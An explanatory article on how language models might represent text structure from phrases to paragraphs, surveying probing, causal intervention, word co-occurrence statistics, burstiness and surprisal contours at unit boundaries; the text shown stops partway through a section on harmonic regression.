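# Text structure in language models, from phrases to paragraphs

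## What are the levels of text, and what would count as representing them?

In written text, words combine into phrases, phrases into clauses, clauses into sentences, and sentences into paragraphs. Grammars describe the smaller units in detail, style guides describe the larger ones, and readers rely on all of them, mostly without noticing. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its basic training by predicting the next piece of raw text, in which nobody has marked the phrases or clauses. Models trained this way write grammatical sentences and orderly paragraphs, but this doesn't show how they do it. A model might form distinct internal states for phrase, sentence and paragraph, or it might carry only a blend of nearer and more distant context, with no boundaries between units.

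### One passage and its units

A short invented passage supplies the examples:

> The volcano above the town erupted on Monday. Ash covered the roofs because the wind blew from the north. By evening the lava had reached the harbour.
>
> However, few residents held insurance. Most insurers had stopped offering policies after claims rose. The town council wants to create a fund that would pay for repairs.

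A phrase is a group of words that works as one piece of a clause. "The volcano above the town" is a noun phrase, and "it" could replace the whole phrase. A clause is a verb with its subject and whatever else depends on the verb; the subject may go unstated, as in "offering policies". A sentence, in writing, runs from a capital letter to a full stop or equivalent mark and holds one or more clauses. A paragraph is a run of sentences between line breaks, normally on one topic.

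People who study discourse, meaning how the parts of a longer text connect, also use the elementary discourse unit (EDU). It is the smallest segment in an analysis of discourse and is usually about a clause long. In *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual*, the guide for a collection of 385 annotated Wall Street Journal articles, Carlson and Marcu start from the clause and then make exceptions. A clause that opens with "because" or "after" is an EDU, and so is a relative clause with a verb in it. A clause that merely completes the main verb isn't a separate EDU, so "wants to create a fund" is not split. The passage has eleven clauses but nine EDUs under these rules.

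| Sentence | Text, with a slash between EDUs | Clauses | Noun and prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The volcano above the town erupted on Monday. | 1 | the volcano above the town; above the town; the town; on Monday |
| 1.2 | Ash covered the roofs / because the wind blew from the north. | 2 | ash; the roofs; the wind; from the north; the north |
| 1.3 | By evening the lava had reached the harbour. | 1 | by evening; the lava; the harbour |
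| 2.1 | However, few residents held insurance. | 1 | few residents; insurance |
| 2.2 | Most insurers had stopped offering policies / after claims rose. | 3 | most insurers; policies; claims |
| 2.3 | The town council wants to create a fund / that would pay for repairs. | 3 | the town council; a fund that would pay for repairs; for repairs; repairs |

The units do not always nest neatly. In sentence 2.3, the noun phrase "a fund that would pay for repairs" contains a whole clause, and an EDU boundary cuts the phrase in two. Annotators also disagree about where to put EDU boundaries. Carlson and Marcu split "Officials said / they expect flat sales" into two EDUs, while other corpora leave such sentences whole, according to *Cross-lingual and cross-domain discourse segmentation of entire documents* (2017). Carlson and Marcu concede that the line between discourse and syntax "can be very blurry".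 They show four wordings of the same news about Xerox's earnings, with nearly the same content. Three have two EDUs each, and the fourth, a single clause, has one. Any finding that a model represents EDUs therefore depends on the annotation rules used to define them.

Sentences and paragraphs are easier to identify, because punctuation and line breaks mark them. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) treats the division of a document into paragraphs, sentences and words as a shallow tree, at most three levels deep. It contrasts this with the much deeper trees that some discourse theories build by joining elementary discourse units (EDUs) through relations such as cause or elaboration.

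Word choice also shows structure. "Because" and "However" are discourse markers, words that signal how one stretch of text relates to another. "Ash" and "lava" belong to the topical vocabulary of the first paragraph, and "insurers", "policies" and "claims" to that of the second, while "town" appears in both.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Frequent words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones tend to be split into several. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* explains that a model with a separate entry for every word and word variant would need a far larger network. Tokens that end a unit of text, such as a full stop or a paragraph break, are called boundary tokens.

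At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. (The term also refers to the probabilities of tokens in a given stretch of text.) Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occurred at each position gives the probability of the whole text.

Surprisal expresses the same quantity on a more convenient scale. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred:

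surprisal of token t = −log₂ p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

Suppose that after "Ash covered the" a model gives "roofs" a probability of 1/4 and "piano" a probability of 1/1024. The surprisal is then 2 bits for "roofs" and 10 bits for "piano". Multiplying probabilities adds their surprisals, so if "because" then follows "roofs" with probability 1/32, or 5 bits, the two words together have a surprisal of 7 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/128.

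A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or more, before making a prediction. Each layer holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In a transformer, the standard design, the new hidden state is the old one plus the output of two components (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The attention component brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at "harbour" can depend on everything from "The volcano" up to that point, but on nothing after it. Researchers can examine these vectors to find out whether the model keeps any record of being inside a clause or at the end of a paragraph.

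### Reading a hidden state

Researchers usually look for these representations with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states. They collect hidden states from many sentences, label each one (for example, by whether it comes from the last word of a clause), train the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

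A high score shows that the information is present in the vectors, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues add that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even compute the property from information that any faithful record of the text would contain.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure that last danger. They compared part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary received a tag at random and kept it wherever it occurred. No language model could have learned these random tags from text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the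 two tasks its selectivity. On hidden states from the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its success on real tags is correspondingly weaker evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure also changed which layer looked better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

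Control tasks have a weakness because a probe can recover random tags attached to words from any hidden state that preserves the word's identity, and most hidden states do. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence indicated it was the best.

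For the levels of text, the most likely confound is position rather than word identity. Later paragraphs contain later tokens, so a probe for "second paragraph" could succeed by detecting only how far into the text a token is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would apply here, though it studies reasoning. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state, copied from a chain of reasoning into another run, would correct that run's answer, and earlier states did so more often than later ones. Shuffling the true labels among states at the same position produces a control probe that can use only position to predict them. All 50 real probes in the main comparison outperformed this control.

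A different standard is to compare probes with a text-only baseline, a predictor given nothing but the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next: a change within a character, between characters, or in the story's world. The probes beat a guess based on overall frequencies for at least four events ahead. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on a separate model's numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes significantly outperformed this baseline only for the next event. Without it, the first result would have looked like evidence that the models plan four events ahead.

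### Changing a hidden state

Researchers test whether a model uses information by changing a hidden state and checking whether the output changes as predicted, a method called causal intervention. In amnesic probing, they delete what a probe has found. If the probe reads a property along a direction w in the vector h, they replace h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes the component along w, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. In activation patching, they copy part of a hidden state from the model's run on one text into its run on another and check whether the output moves towards that of the first text. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden state throughout generation. A drop in performance after deletion is evidence that the model used the information, provided the deletion did not damage other information. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the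 model did not use it, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A probe's success is a poor guide to the outcome of an intervention. When Jung and colleagues steered along a direction that their probe used for social events, the share of such events in one model's stories rose or fell as intended at higher strengths. They found no comparable control in another model, where the probe worked about as well.

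### Four tests

Philosophers draw a similar line between information and use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) identify three notions of representation in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. A state may carry information about something, carry it in a form the system could use, or carry information that the system does use. They do not rank the three, since each suits different research. The first is too permissive for the levels of text, though, because a state that correlates with the end of a paragraph also correlates with the end of a sentence, with a full stop and with the number of tokens since the last line break, and would count as representing all of them.

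Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets four stricter conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman regards the four together as sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), paraphrasing the philosopher Harding, adds that a state must be capable of being wrong. A state for "end of sentence" would meet that condition if it switched on after the full stop in "Dr. Lopez", where no sentence ends.

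These accounts specify when a state represents something, but not whether it represents a sentence rather than a paragraph or the last dozen words. Deciding that takes more specific tests. The following four combine the general requirement of information and use with two requirements specific to levels.

1. A probe reads the unit from hidden states better than a predictor reads it from surface cues.
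2. The signal for the unit comes apart from the signals for other units.
3. The signal changes at the unit's boundary and not merely after a fixed number of tokens.
4. Altering the signal changes the model's output as predicted.

The surface cues in test 1 include punctuation, capital letters, position and telltale words. For example, the capital letter in "However" marks the start of a sentence, so a probe that detects the start there provides very little evidence that the model represents sentences.

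Test 2 is harder to pass than it looks because large units end where small ones do. The word "harbour" ends a phrase, a clause, an EDU, a sentence and a paragraph, and a detector of sentence ends would also catch every paragraph end. The useful comparison is between the break after sentence 1.2, which ends only a sentence, and the break after 1.3, which also ends a paragraph. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, try to separate scales by how fast a signal varies, assigning 2 to 8 tokens to the clause, 8 to 32 to the sentence and 32 to 256 to the paragraph. These bands are a good first filter, but they are defined by length, which test 3 controls for.

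A signal that reset every eight words would fit sentences 1.1 and 1.3, which have eight words each, but not 1.2, which has eleven, or 2.1, which has five. In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) study the integration window, the stretch of earlier text that measurably affects a model's current hidden state or prediction. They call a window position-yoked if a word's influence depends only on its distance, and structure-yoked if it also depends on whether a boundary lies between that word and the current position. To measure the window, they swap one word and record how much later hidden states change. They first remove punctuation and capitals so that no trivial cue marks the boundary, and they run the same procedure on an untrained network for comparison.

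Test 4 requires a specific prediction. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that distinguishes the end of a paragraph from the end of a sentence inside one, and removes it at the end of sentence 1.3. A paragraph break and the word "insurance" should both become less likely, while "ash" and "lava" should stay likely and grammar should be unaffected. A change of equal size in a random direction should not make the paragraph break or "insurance" less likely.

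### Good prediction without distinct levels

A model could fail several of these tests and still predict text very well, because training rewards only accurate probabilities. Much of the information that determines the next token is in the nearby text. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that language models learn the statistics of short token sequences first and more complex structure later. Tamkin and colleagues tested BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words using the context on both sides. They found that the information useful for this task was similar to the information needed for part-of-speech tagging, but not very similar to the information needed to identify a document's topic.

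Longer context helps, but it may help gradually. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that average surprisal falls along a smooth power-law curve as the amount of preceding text grows. A model that gave distant tokens less weight could produce this curve. So could a model with sharp internal boundaries, because sentences and paragraphs end at different positions in different documents and averaging would blur them.

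A model can also use surface cues instead of representing a unit. It can detect that a sentence has ended by attending to the full stop when needed, without keeping a record of the sentence as a unit. It would then fail test 1, but its predictions would be no worse. A model could also fail test 2 without predicting any worse. Suppose it had a single internal quantity for the size of a break, small after a clause, larger after a sentence and largest after a paragraph. Later layers could use this quantity to predict full stops, "However" and a change of vocabulary, each at about the right moment. The model would pass test 4 for breaks in general and might pass test 3, but it would have one graded scale where a grammarian distinguishes several kinds of unit.

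## How do word statistics change with distance in a text?

A language model learns from regularities in text, so if it represents sentences and paragraphs, the text itself should contain some trace of them. Pairs of tokens are the simplest place to look. After "lava", another "lava" is more likely than usual five tokens later, and often fifty tokens later too. The number of tokens by which two positions differ is their lag, n. The co-occurrence covariance, C(n), measures how strongly the two positions are linked. For a first token a and a second token b,

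C(n) = P(a, then b n positions later) − P(a)P(b)

The first term is the probability of finding the pair at that spacing, whatever lies between. The second is what that probability would be if the two tokens were independent. C(n) is positive when the pair occurs more often than chance predicts and negative when it occurs less often.

Suppose that volcano paragraphs make up 5% of a text, and that "lava" makes up 2% of the tokens in them and occurs nowhere else. Its overall rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, so two independent positions would both hold "lava" with probability one in a million. Two positions in the same paragraph have a 0.05 probability of being in a volcano paragraph, where each holds "lava" with probability 0.02. Both therefore hold it with probability 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 20 in a million, which is 20 times the rate for independent positions. The covariance is the difference,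 19 in a million.

Suppose every paragraph has 100 tokens and its topic is independent of the others. Two positions n tokens apart then share a paragraph with probability 1 − n/100. Pairs in different paragraphs contribute nothing to the covariance, so the covariance of "lava" with itself is 19 × (1 − n/100) in a million. It falls in a straight line to 9.5 in a million at lag 50 and to zero at lag 100. Distance within a paragraph makes no difference in this example, and the covariance falls only because longer lags cross a paragraph break more often.

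C(n) is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, and a real vocabulary has thousands of tokens. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which makes 67 million entries at each lag, and summarises the table by its largest singular value. This is the greatest covariance between the two positions that any choice of weights can produce, where every token has one weight for the first position and another for the second, and the squares of each set of weights add up to one. The largest singular value combines evidence from words that behave alike. If ten volcano words each had the statistics of "lava", the largest singular value of their part of the table would be 190 in a million, ten times the figure for "lava" alone.

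Frequent tokens weigh heavily in this summary because covariance measures a difference in probability, not a ratio. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and never follows itself, its covariance with itself at lag 1 is −2,500 in a million, more than a hundred times the size of the effect for "lava". The largest singular value therefore measures the strength of the strongest link at each lag, but does not distinguish links produced by grammar from those produced by topic.

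### Grammar links neighbours, topic links passages

"The" makes a noun likely in the next word or two, whatever the document is about, and has almost no bearing on the word fifty places later. "Lava" has little effect on the grammar of a later sentence but makes "ash" more likely there. Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues (2004), in *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, built a model of text that gives each kind of dependence its own component. The syntactic component is a hidden Markov model. It assigns each word to an unobserved class, and each class depends only on the class before it or, in a version with a longer memory, on the last three. The other component is a topic model, in which each topic is a list of words with probabilities. The combined model generates a document in these steps:

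1. Draw the document's mix of topics, such as 70% volcanoes and 30% insurance.
2. For each word, draw a topic from this mix, and draw a class given the preceding class or classes.
3. If the class is the one set aside for content words, draw the word from the topic's list. Otherwise, draw it from the list belonging to the class.

The classes supply a template, such as "the … of the …", and the topics fill the gaps. Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model to about 38,000 documents with 13 million words, without giving it any information about parts of speech or subject matter. One class contained "in", "for", "to" and "on", another contained "he", "it" and "you", and one topic contained "blood", "heart", "pressure" and "lungs". When they fitted a topic model alone to the same documents, "the" was the top word in most topics.

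The words assigned to the syntactic classes depended on the collection. In 1,713 machine-learning papers, they included "model", "algorithm" and "network", because nearly every paper uses these words in much the same way. The model therefore separates words whose frequency varies between documents from words whose frequency doesn't, which only roughly matches the distinction between content words and function words. The combined model fitted the text better than either component alone, but it was no better at sorting documents by genre. Its accuracy was 41% to 45%, against 51% for the topic model alone, with standard errors of about 7 points. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the combined model had less data for learning topics, since it assigned only about a fifth of the words to them.

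This is good evidence that short-range and long-range dependence can be separated using only word statistics, but it doesn't show that there are levels in between. The mix of topics stays fixed for a whole document, and the model draws each word's topic separately, so in the model two content words 500 places apart are as closely related as two that are 5 apart. Apart from a class for the punctuation that ends sentences, the model contains only word classes and documents.

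### Where the vocabulary changes

In real documents the topical vocabulary shifts along the way. Linguists call the ties that repeated and related words create between sentences lexical cohesion, and a point where few words carry over is a likely change of subject. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, turned this idea into an algorithm for dividing explanatory articles into subtopics:

1. Set aside 898 very common words and reduce the others to their roots, so that "erupted" counts as "erupt".
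2. Cut the text into sequences of 20 tokens. Real sentences vary too much in length for a fair comparison.
3. At every gap between sequences, compare a block of text before the gap with a block after it, each about as long as a paragraph. The score is the sum over all words of (count before × count after), divided by √(sum of squared counts before × sum of squared counts after). It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical proportions.
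4. Smooth the scores by averaging each with its neighbours.
5. Compute a depth for every gap. From the gap, follow the scores up to the nearest peak on each side and add the two rises. A gap scoring 0.2 between peaks of 0.5 and 0.6 has a depth of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
6. Accept gaps whose depth exceeds a cutoff, set at the article's mean depth minus one standard deviation (or minus half of one, for fewer boundaries). Keep boundaries at least three sequences apart and place them at paragraph breaks.

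The passage about the volcano shows why the blocks need to be long. Its first paragraph has 14 different content words and its second has 16, and they share only "town", so the score at the break is 1/√(14 × 16), or 0.07. This low score is weak evidence of a change of subject, because no content word repeats inside either paragraph, so neighbouring sentences within a paragraph would score zero. Word repetition becomes informative only over longer stretches. In a 21-paragraph article that Hearst analyses, "continent", "shoreline" and "species" appear often between sentences 37 and 51, where the article explains how the moon helped life to evolve. These words have little in common outside the article, but they mark the subtopic by appearing and disappearing together.

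Hearst compared TextTiling with the judgements of seven readers on each of 12 magazine articles and found that they corresponded well. On average, the readers saw a change of topic at only 39.1% of the paragraph breaks. Writers also start new paragraphs to make a page easier to read, most visibly in the narrow columns of newspapers. A change of vocabulary therefore suggests a new subtopic, which often runs over several paragraphs, more reliably than it suggests a new paragraph. TextTiling also cannot show that vocabulary changes exactly at paragraph breaks, because its last step places the boundaries there.

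Topics that continue across paragraph breaks also change the shape of C(n). If 60% of the paragraph breaks in the "lava" example left the topic unchanged, the covariance would be about 11 in a million at lag 100, instead of zero, and about 7 in a million at lag 200.

### Words that come in bursts

TextTiling finds clusters of words by comparing blocks. Another approach is to record the gaps between successive uses of a single word. A word scattered at random has many short gaps and exponentially fewer long ones. A bursty word has more very short and very long gaps than a randomly scattered one, as if its uses attracted one another. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) calls this "self-attraction".

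Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured the gaps between successive uses of a word in 200 million words from an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" each occurred about once every 820 words. The gaps for both followed a stretched exponential, a curve in which the probability of a gap longer than τ is exp(−aτ^s). The shape parameter s is 1 for words placed at random and smaller for words whose uses cluster more. It was 0.85 for "also" and 0.46 for "theory". The fitted curves imply that about 40% of the gaps for "theory" are shorter than 82 words, a tenth of the average gap. The share is 14% for "also" and would be just under 10% for a word placed at random.

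Across 2,128 common words, a word's meaning predicted its burstiness, or how much its uses cluster together, somewhat better than its frequency did. Names such as "Darwin" were the burstiest, followed by ordinary nouns and simple verbs. Verbs of thinking and words such as "everyone" were more evenly spread, and words such as "hence" more evenly still. Altmann and colleagues explain this by how far a word's use depends on the current subject, since "hence" is useful in arguments on any subject. The stretched exponential describes the distribution of long gaps between uses of a word. For gaps shorter than about 50 words, the distribution has a peak specific to each word, which they attribute to syntax and local discourse.

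Burstiness fades when moving from words to letters, but long-range correlations remain. *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, 2012) compares the word "prince" with the letter "e" in *War and Peace*. The standard deviation of the gaps between occurrences, divided by their mean, is about 1 for random placement. It was 3.86 for "prince" and 0.83 for "e", so the letter isn't bursty. Yet for both, the number of occurrences in a long window varied much more than it would by chance. Shuffling the order of the gaps removed this excess variation for "e" but left most of it for "prince", where it comes from the uneven gap lengths themselves. The letter isn't bursty because it occurs in so many words that others fill the long gaps left by any one of them, but some stretches of text still contain more "e"s than others.

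Two further manipulations support a topical origin. Across ten novels, shuffling the words destroyed most of the long-range correlation between letters, while replacing every occurrence of a word with the same random string of letters preserved most of it. The correlation therefore comes from where words recur, not from how they are spelled. For topical nouns such as "prince", it began at roughly 100 to 1,000 characters, which Altmann and colleagues describe as the scale of a paragraph, although the lower end of that range is no longer than a long sentence.

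A topic rarely depends on one word, so Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, extend the measurement to groups of related words. They removed the 100 most frequent words and the very rare ones from 28 books, then replaced each remaining word with a fixed vector that reflects its meaning. They found the 20 directions along which each book's vectors vary most. One direction in *War and Peace* runs from "really" and "yourself" to "regiment", "infantry" and "cavalry". They counted the 5% of word positions that scored highest along a direction as events and measured the gaps between them. For the military direction, the standard deviation of the gaps was 1.88 times the mean, compared with about 0.98 for words in random order.

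The more demanding control rearranged the words to keep the original's long-range pattern of common and rare words but break up clusters of words with related meanings. The rearranged text was no burstier than a random shuffle, and the original was burstier than both in all 560 combinations of book and direction. Slowly decaying correlations in word frequency are therefore not enough to produce topical clustering.

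### The measured decay

Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast C(n) falls in TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also measured the conditional entropy H_n, the average surprisal of the next token given the n tokens before it, under the true distribution. H_n depends on all n of those tokens, whereas C(n) depends only on the tokens at two positions. Both fall approximately as power laws, meaning in proportion to n raised to a negative exponent.

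| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay exponent of C(n), β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Lags used to fit β | 1 to 200 | 1 to 32 |
| Decay exponent of H_n, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Context lengths used to fit γ | 1 to 16 tokens | first three points of the curve |

With an exponent of 0.88, doubling the lag reduces the correlation to 54% of its value, and going from lag 10 to lag 100 reduces it to 13%. An exponential decay that halved every 10 tokens would leave 0.2% over the same range. The two values of β agree within their errors. In WikiText, a single power law does not fit all lags because the curve bends near lag 32, and Cagnetta and colleagues fitted only the part before the bend. Both collections also show a bump near lag 10, which is more pronounced in WikiText. The researchers ignored it because they wanted a coarse description.

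C(n) can be computed by counting pairs of tokens, but there are too many possible contexts to compute H_n by counting. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion contexts of three tokens, and most never occur. Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models instead. A model's average surprisal after n tokens of context is an upper bound on H_n, because it can never be lower than that of the true distribution. For example, if two tokens are equally likely, the true average surprisal is 1 bit, and a model that gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 averages 1.21 bits.

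To tighten the bound, they trained new models from scratch on larger and larger samples of each collection. For short contexts, the curves from successive models converged, and they took the curve that the models approached as H_n. Over the fitted range, each doubling of the context reduces average surprisal by about 20% in TinyStories and 17% in WikiText. Several kinds of network converged on much the same curve, as did a method that looks up matching stretches of text of any length. This is strong evidence that the curve belongs to the text and not to one design of model. (Cagnetta and colleagues go on to use β and γ to predict how fast a model improves with more training data.)

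Estimates from compression programs are consistent with this. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reports that across many languages, the entropy of a text contains a part that grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the text's length. Since H_n is the entropy that each additional token adds, this implies a γ of about 0.2.

The exponents are much less informative about paragraphs than about phrases and sentences. The estimate of γ comes from contexts of up to 16 tokens in TinyStories and even shorter ones in WikiText, where results for longer contexts had not converged. Cagnetta and colleagues say their tests cover distances of up to a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences.

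### Why a smooth curve can hide sentences and paragraphs

The bend near lag 32 may not mark where sentences typically end, because TinyStories also consists of sentences and a single power law describes it up to lag 200. Tamkin and colleagues do, however, put the border between their sentence and paragraph bands at 32. The bump near lag 10 could reflect a typical clause or sentence length, or punctuation habits, but the averaged curve isn't enough to tell which.

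Averaging is the main difficulty, because every lag mixes word pairs in different structural positions. The volcano passage has 49 pairs of words that are 5 apart. Of these, 24 lie within one sentence, 20 cross a sentence boundary inside a paragraph, and 5 cross the paragraph break. At lag 10 the numbers are 4, 30 and 10. The proportions shift gradually as the lag grows, and there is no single lag at which all pairs begin to cross a sentence boundary. H_n has the same problem, because a context of 12 tokens may contain zero, one or two sentence boundaries.

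Text units with sharp boundaries still produce a gradual curve if their lengths vary. In the original "lava" example, the covariance reached zero abruptly at lag 100 because every paragraph was 100 tokens long. If half the tokens are in paragraphs of 50 tokens and half in paragraphs of 200, the covariance falls to 37.5% of its starting value at lag 50, then declines less steeply to zero at lag 200. Each additional paragraph length adds a small bend, and dozens of them merge into a curve. Varying sentence lengths have the same effect on grammatical links at shorter lags, and the two curves add together.

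A smooth curve can also arise in a sequence with no grammar, sentences or topics. Dębowski describes an artificial source, the Santa Fe process, in which each token is a number paired with a 0 or a 1. The source draws the numbers independently, with a few common and most rare, and always pairs a given number with the same bit. The bit is therefore unpredictable only the first time its number appears. As the context grows, the amount by which average surprisal exceeds its long-run level falls as a power law.

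Sorting the pairs by whether a paragraph break separates them recovers information that the averages lose. In the example with equal paragraphs, the average covariance at lag 50 is 9.5 in a million, but it is 19 in a million for pairs within the same paragraph and zero for pairs separated by a break.

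## Does predictability change at the edges of clauses, sentences and paragraphs?

Covariance and conditional entropy average over many positions in a text, which can hide changes at the boundaries between units. Surprisal has a separate value at every token, so researchers can check whether it changes at the ends of clauses, sentences and paragraphs. They call the sequence of surprisals through a text its information contour.

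### The idea of an even flow

Much of this research starts from the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis, which holds that speakers and writers spread information, measured as surprisal, as evenly as grammar allows. The reasoning comes from communications engineering. A noisy channel can carry only so much information per second without errors, and sending much less than that wastes time. If a reader's mind is such a channel, the most efficient text stays close to its capacity throughout.

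A standard example is the optional word "that", which speakers include more often before clauses that are hard to predict, as *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) recounts. Suppose that in "The council announced (that) residents would pay", a clause follows "announced" with probability 1/8, and "residents" opens such a clause with probability 1/32. If the writer never uses "that", "residents" has a surprisal of 8 bits, because it shows both that a clause has started and which word opens it. If the writer always uses "that", the 8 bits are split between "that" (3 bits) and "residents" (5 bits).

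Information can be spread evenly in more than one sense. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measures both the average squared distance of each word's surprisal from the mean and the average squared change in surprisal from one word to the next. The sequences 2, 2, 8, 8 and 2, 8, 2, 8 (in bits) both score 9 on the first measure, but they score 12 and 36 respectively on the second. Tsipidi and colleagues (2024) object that the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis doesn't specify which surprisals count as uniform, or over how much context.

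### Later sentences are harder to predict in isolation

Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, applied the idea to whole documents. They proposed that the average surprisal of a word, given everything before it, stays constant from the first sentence to the last. They had no model that could use a whole document as context, so they tested a consequence:

H(word, given all earlier text) = H(word, given its own sentence so far) − I

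Here H is average surprisal per word, and I is how much earlier sentences reduce it. This reduction should grow as a document goes on, because there is more earlier text to draw on. If the left side is constant, the first term on the right must grow too. For example, if the left side is always 7 bits, and earlier sentences reduce surprisal by half a bit at sentence 2 and a full bit at sentence 20, those two sentences will average 7.5 and 8 bits per word when measured without the earlier text.

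Genzel and Charniak found this rise in Wall Street Journal articles, using a model that predicted each word from the three before it. Surprisal rose even for prepositions and determiners, so rarer words in later sentences were not the only cause. Genzel and Charniak also found the rise within paragraphs, in other genres, and in Russian and Spanish (*Variation of Entropy and Parse Trees of Sentences*, 2003, as reported in Keller, *The Entropy Rate Principle as a Predictor of Processing Effort*, 2004).

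Keller also showed that the effect is weak. In the first 25 sentences of the same newspaper's articles, the correlation between position and surprisal was 0.64 after averaging all the sentences at each position. For individual sentences it was 0.06, so position accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. Later sentences tended to be shorter, and with length held constant the correlation was 0.08, which is small but reliable.

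A rise in surprisal measured without context doesn't prove that surprisal in context is constant. In *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) used neural language models to measure surprisal in context directly and found no clear evidence that it is constant. *Is Information Density Uniform* reports that in illustrated stories in 13 languages, surprisal given the earlier text fell as the story went on, whereas a constant rate would have kept it level.

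### Predicting surprisal from position

Tsipidi and colleagues (2024) proposed the structured context hypothesis: a text's information contour depends partly on where each token sits in the hierarchy of discourse units. They tested it on 347 English newspaper articles and 256 specialist texts in Spanish. Annotators had analysed these under Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which builds a single deep tree of EDUs for each document. A regression predicted each token's surprisal from its length and the surprisal of the token before it. The researchers then added four groups of predictors, which the word "reached" in "By evening the lava had reached the harbour" can illustrate:

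- **Relative position:** how far through a unit the token is. Five of the sentence's eight words come before "reached", so its value is 5/8.
- **Nearest boundary:** the distance to the closer edge of the unit. Two words follow "reached", which gives 2/8.
- **Hierarchical position:** where each unit sits in the next one up. This sentence is the last of three in its paragraph, and the paragraph is the first of two.
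- **Transitions:** how many steps a parser takes to open and close branches of the tree around this point.

Every group improved predictions on held-out text. Relative position did best in English and hierarchical position in Spanish. Nearest boundary did worse than relative position, so surprisal tends to differ between the start and end of a unit rather than between its edges and middle. The improvements were statistically reliable, but Tsipidi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements accounted for only "a small portion" of the variation around the average rate.

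Predictors from the RST trees outperformed those from paragraphs and sentences alone. But RST trees have smaller units as well as more levels, so the advantage could come largely from marking clause boundaries rather than from the deeper hierarchy.

### Waves stretched to fit each unit

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, made the hypothesis more specific. Their harmonic surprisal hypothesis holds that surprisal rises and falls periodically, with periods that match the units of the text. They tested it with harmonic regression, which fits a curve as a sum of sines and cosines:

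predicted surprisal = baseline terms + Σₖ [aₖ sin(2πkt/U) + bₖ cos(2πkt/U)]

In ordinary harmonic regression U is fixed, but here it is the length, in tokens, of the unit that contains the token, and t is the token's position in that unit. The wave with k = 1 completes one cycle per unit, however long the unit is, and the wave with k = 2 completes two. Tsipidi and colleagues call this time scaling. In the volcano passage, the sentence-scaled wave with k = 1 completes one cycle over the eight words of sentence 1.1 and one over the eleven words of 1.2. The EDU-scaled wave with k = 1 completes two cycles in 1.2, one over "Ash covered the roofs" and a longer one over "because the wind blew from the north". Waves scaled to the whole document are the reference, since they do not depend on the boundaries inside it.

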